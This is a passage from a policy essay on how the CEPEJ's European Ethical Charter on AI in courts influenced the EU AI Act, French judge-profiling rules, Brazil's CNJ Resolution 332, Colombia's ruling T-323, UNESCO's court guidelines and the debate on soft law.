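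The working group was more concerned about threats and insults against named judges on social media. Courts had by then published about 1.3 million decisions online and would eventually publish nearly two million a year. A judge who wants their name hidden must ask individually and show a specific risk, and the rules are unclear on whether the request delays publication. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union, called for removing the names of all judges and registry staff in every type of case, and pointed out that Luxembourg already did this.

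The working group agreed almost unanimously. It proposed removing the names of judges, registry staff and lawyers from every decision before publication, and keeping the profiling ban unchanged. The National Bar Council still wanted judges' names to remain, but insisted that lawyers' names also be removed if judges' were.

This would go further than the precaution that Ronsin and Lampos suggested, which would have depended on the type of case and level of court. The ban would still have a purpose, because the proposal would let legal publishers and software companies sign agreements with the Cour de cassation and pay for fuller versions of decisions, which might include the judges' names. Those companies could then know who decided a case, while ordinary readers of the public database could not.

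### Judge profiling under the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 33. Software that profiles judges for lawyers falls outside point 8(a) of Annex III. In an EU country without a ban like France's, the main legal limit on such a product would be data protection law, since a judge's name and record are personal data.

If a court administration used software to evaluate its judges, a different part of the Act might apply. Point 4 of Annex III covers employment, including systems meant to monitor and evaluate people's performance at work or to inform decisions on promotion. It does not mention judges, and one could argue that they hold an independent office and are not workers whom the administration manages. If point 4 applies, the tool would be high-risk without exemption because it profiles people.

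The French ban may not cover such a tool. It prohibits "reuse", which in the French code on public information means use for purposes other than the public service for which an authority produced a document. A court administration could argue that studying its own judges' decisions is part of running the courts. That reading would also allow the private analysis that the CEPEJ favoured. But point 4 of the AI Act would let a court president use the same figures in a promotion decision if the system met the high-risk requirements.

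## How much has a non-binding Charter influenced UNESCO and national courts?

The Charter had no clear influence on the AI Act's rules for courts or France's profiling ban. Several court authorities, including some outside Europe, have openly acknowledged its influence on them, but that influence may have been large or very small.

The weakest evidence that the Charter influenced a later text is a general principle that both share, such as human oversight, since drafters could have taken it from dozens of other documents. The AI Act's court provisions offer only this kind of evidence. A text that names the Charter is better evidence because its drafters knew of it, though they may have cited it without relying on it. The best evidence is a shared provision that few other documents contain. The Charter has at least two such provisions, a litigant's right to object to AI processing and the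 rule that nobody should alter judgments before a system learns from them.

### Brazil turned much of the Charter into binding rules

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees every court in the country except the Supreme Federal Court. Its *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020) set rules on the ethics, transparency and governance of AI in the judiciary. One recital cites the Charter by its full title, and the next notes that Brazil had no specific rules of its own on the subject. The CNJ replaced this resolution with Resolution 615 in 2025.

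The 2020 resolution has chapters on fundamental rights, non-discrimination, transparency, quality, security and user control. These chapters follow the Charter's five principles in nearly the same order, and their details are also similar, with some important exceptions.

| Subject | Charter | Resolution 332 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Certified sources; nobody should modify judgments before the system learns from them | Secure sources, preferably governmental; the system must prevent changes before training and keep a copy of the data for each version |
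| Notice to litigants | In clear language, including whether the AI tool's solution is binding | In clear and precise language, stressing that the solution is not binding |
| Right to object to AI processing | Yes | No |
| Discrimination in a system | Consider ways to limit or neutralise it | Correct it, or stop using the system and record the reasons |
| Criminal cases | Most extreme reservations about profiling individuals | Discouraged, especially for predictive decisions; allowed for help with calculating sentences, checking for repeat offences and sorting files |
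| Reporting | Self-review is "desirable" | Courts must report every AI project and every adverse event to the CNJ |

The rule on training data and Article 17 are both distinctive borrowings from the Charter. Article 17 requires AI models to bring "incremento, e não restrição" (increase, not restriction) to the autonomy of judges and court staff, which is almost a translation of a sentence in the Charter's fifth principle. The CNJ (2020) also used that principle's name, "Sob o controle do usuário" (under user control), as a panel title in its programme for an event on the resolution.

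The CNJ required that Brazilian litigants be told when a court was using AI, but it left out the right to object to that use. It also put more emphasis than the CEPEJ on consistency between judgments. Under Article 5, AI should help courts to treat "absolutely equal" cases equally, whereas the CEPEJ worried that software would push judges towards the majority view.

Brazil's most important additions concern enforcement. Courts had to deposit their AI models on Sinapses, a platform run by the CNJ, and the CNJ had to publish a list of the models in use. A court could not develop a tool that duplicated another court's project, and it needed prior authorisation for facial recognition. Article 26 required the authorities to investigate any breach of the resolution and, where appropriate, punish those responsible.

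Brazilian lawyers have continued to read the resolution alongside the Charter. Souza's *Ética e Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* compares the resolution's provisions with the Charter's principles as part of a commentary meant to help interpret them.

### Colombia: one source among many

In January 2023, a Colombian appeal judge used ChatGPT, released two months earlier, in a case about a child with autism. The child's mother wanted his health insurer to waive its charges and pay for his transport to therapy. The judge asked the chatbot questions and copied its answers into the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court then reviewed whether a judge or a machine had decided the case.

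The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) found no violation of due process. The judge had identified the relevant law, reasoned through the case and reached a decision before consulting ChatGPT, so the program had not replaced him. He had also kept the child's personal data out of his questions. But he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility.

The court named the Charter in a survey of at least ten international documents, including texts from UNESCO, the G7 and the World Economic Forum. It singled out the Charter as specific to the courts, unlike the general documents it had discussed until then. It then summarised the Charter's five principles and reproduced the CEPEJ's four categories of use.

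The summary mostly follows the Charter's headings. It translates the odd phrase "intangible data" as "datos intangibles" without explaining that it means nobody should modify the judgments. It also says the Charter authorises external audits, although only the heading does so and the text beneath makes them optional. The CNJ, by contrast, had turned the substance of the data rule into an instruction a software developer could follow.

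At the end of its judgment, Colombia's Constitutional Court told judges and court staff to apply twelve principles of its own, including transparency, privacy, human control, verification and "non-substitution of human rationality". None of the twelve is unique to the Charter, and UNESCO's general recommendation on AI ethics, which the court also summarised, covers several of the same subjects. Although the court named the Charter, its list of principles is not good evidence that it borrowed from the Charter.

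The court also seems to have given the AI Act closer attention than the Charter because the Act is law in Europe, although neither binds Colombia. It wrote two paragraphs on the Charter and seven on the EU, and quoted the Act's provision on court software in full. When it turned to national and regional regulation, it said it would concentrate on the EU and the United States because their rules can strongly influence those of other countries.

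### Spain, France, and England and Wales

In *Does soft law matter?*, Schmidt (2026) gives two European examples of the Charter's influence. A Spanish state committee on the administration of justice explicitly based its 2024 AI policy on the Charter's principles. The Conseil d'Etat acknowledged the Charter as an inspiration for its own charter on AI in the French administrative courts, dated 11 December 2025.

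Schmidt is secretary of the CEPEJ's working group on cyberjustice and AI, so he has a professional interest in showing that its work has influence. Both examples name the Charter, and anyone can check them, but he does not say which provisions the Spanish and French drafters adopted or changed. Spain and France send representatives to the CEPEJ, and Schmidt says its members promote its guidelines at home, so a mention of the Charter in those countries is less surprising than one in Brazil.

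The judiciary of England and Wales took a more practical approach in its guidance of December 2023, which it has since updated. UNESCO (2024) drew on that guidance in its draft guidelines for courts when it advised judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as available to everyone, and not to use a chatbot to research matters they cannot assess for themselves.

This advice is for a judge using a general-purpose program alone, whereas the CEPEJ was writing mainly about specialised software that a company designs and a court administration buys. Both share the general idea that the judge remains responsible for the result, but a similarity this general is the weakest grade of evidence that the Charter influenced the advice.

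### UNESCO's survey and guidelines

Between September 2023 and April 2024, UNESCO surveyed judges and their staff, prosecutors and lawyers. More than 500 people in 96 countries responded, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. That is about five per country, too few to describe any single judiciary. Of the respondents, 44% had already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training.

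UNESCO published draft guidelines in August 2024, with thirteen principles and separate advice for courts and for individual judges. It launched the final version, with fifteen principles, in London on 4 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. On the same day, the CEPEJ opened the meeting at which it adopted its own guidelines on generative AI. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* explains that UNESCO offers its text as a reference point for national and local rules and does not promote a single model.

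The 2024 draft cites the Charter once, in an endnote that lists guidance from courts and other public bodies. The notes to the thirteen principles don't mention it. Most of those notes cite UNESCO's own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and several cite ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019.

The principles themselves overlap with the Charter's but differ in emphasis:

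- **Human oversight.** UNESCO tells courts not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions that may harm people's rights. The CEPEJ was more specific about what a judge needs, namely access to the decisions and data behind a result and the freedom to depart from it.
- **Audits.** UNESCO is firmer. A court should make sure, when it acquires a system, that the supplier agrees to allow audits and cooperate with them.
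- **Litigants' rights.** UNESCO would let parties contest decisions that a judge took with the support of AI, and would have courts draw up consent procedures for personal data. It does not give parties the Charter's right to object to AI processing.

UNESCO's draft has some indirect links to the Charter. Its definition of generative AI comes from a 2024 note by the CEPEJ's working group. UNESCO also listed Brazil's 2020 resolution, which borrows from the Charter, among the few official rules then available. The draft recommends certification for AI tools used in the judiciary. Matthieu Quiniou, who wrote the CEPEJ's study on certifying AI tools, contributed to the draft as an expert and may have suggested this recommendation, but the draft does not record who proposed what. Judging by the draft, UNESCO knew the Charter and agreed with much of it, but worked mainly from its own material.

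UNESCO now also helps courts write their rules. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, Colombia's judicial council worked with UNESCO on its guidelines for generative AI after the Corte Constitucional ordered it to issue guidance within four months. Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support* reports that Paraguay's Supreme Court also adopted an AI policy with UNESCO's support. In 2020 the CNJ had few models for court AI other than the Charter, but a court starting today has several, some of which come with technical help.

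### Criticism of the Charter as soft law

The Charter's most obvious weakness is enforcement. Schmidt, who defends soft law, accepts that the CEPEJ is neither a supervisory nor a monitoring body, and says it helps states put existing standards into practice rather than setting new ones. If he is right, the parts of the Charter that restate Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights can rely on the Convention's authority, but the right to object to AI processing has little support outside the Charter. That may help to explain why the CNJ, UNESCO in its draft and the EU all left that right out.

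In UNESCO's survey of people who work in courts, 73% of respondents wanted mandatory regulation, according to UNDP's *Asia Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action*.

The Charter's wording is also too general to settle many practical questions. Silva concludes in *A Aplicação dos Princípios da Carta Europeia de Ética* that the Charter's principles can be only partly adapted to the Brazilian courts, and stresses the need for regulation. UNESCO saw the same limit in any general text, including its own, and advised each court organisation to write rules on which systems its staff may use, for which tasks and under what conditions. The CEPEJ's later Assessment Tool addresses some of this criticism, but it too is voluntary.

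No one has to report on how they apply the Charter. Such a duty could resemble the CNJ's requirement that courts disclose each project's costs, its intended and actual results, and the people responsible for it.

The CEPEJ wrote the Charter almost four years before the release of ChatGPT. The Charter's rule on certified sources covers the judgments that go into a system but does little about chatbots that invent judgments. UNESCO noted reports from the United States, South Africa and Brazil of court decisions or legal filings that cited nonexistent rulings. The CEPEJ has since filled this gap in the Charter with an information note in February 2024 and its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025).

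### The case for soft law

One argument for soft law is that it can be faster than legislation, though it is not always quick. The CEPEJ went from its first survey of member states to the Charter in about eight months, whereas the AI Act's main requirements for court software will apply more than six years after the European Commission proposed them. However, UNESCO planned to publish its guidelines in November 2024 and launched them thirteen months late. The CEPEJ's first note on generative AI appeared fifteen months after ChatGPT and a year after the Colombian judge used the chatbot.

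Soft law can also influence countries that a regional body has no power over. Brazil and Colombia do not belong to the Council of Europe, yet authorities in both countries studied the Charter, and Brazil's took rules from it. Ronsin and Lampos wrote in the Charter's expert study that legislation alone "seems vain" because the technology crosses borders. Brazil's experience partly supports their argument, since the principles reached it without a treaty but bound its courts only after the CNJ put them into a resolution with reporting duties and penalties.

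The same example is the best support for the claim that soft law supplies wording for later rules. Schmidt claims more broadly that the Charter addressed several crucial issues before the AI Act and the Framework Convention did. The Charter does predate both texts, but that does not show that the drafters of either one used it.

Schmidt also points to the European Court of Human Rights, which can give soft law some legal effect by using it to interpret the Convention. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), a case about an overly strict electronic filing requirement, the Court referred to the CEPEJ's guidelines on the subject when considering the right of access to a court. It could use the Charter in the same way in a future case about AI. According to Schmidt, the Court has so far given only one judgment on AI, which concerned facial recognition in Russia. He cites no judgment that relies on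 the Charter.

He also argues that the CEPEJ's guidelines carry authority because representatives of all the member states adopt them unanimously. But most of those representatives come from justice ministries, and a ministry can agree more easily to a text that imposes no duties. A ministry's agreement also does not commit the judges who will use the software.

The uptake in Brazil, Spain and France shows that a text without legal force can influence rule-makers, contrary to one criticism of the Charter. It does not resolve the criticism about enforcement, because an authority can cite the Charter without any court changing how it buys or uses software. Testing whether courts have changed would require records of which systems they use, what went wrong and whether anyone stopped using a tool as a result. Brazil's 2020 resolution required courts to produce such records, but the Charter does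 not.
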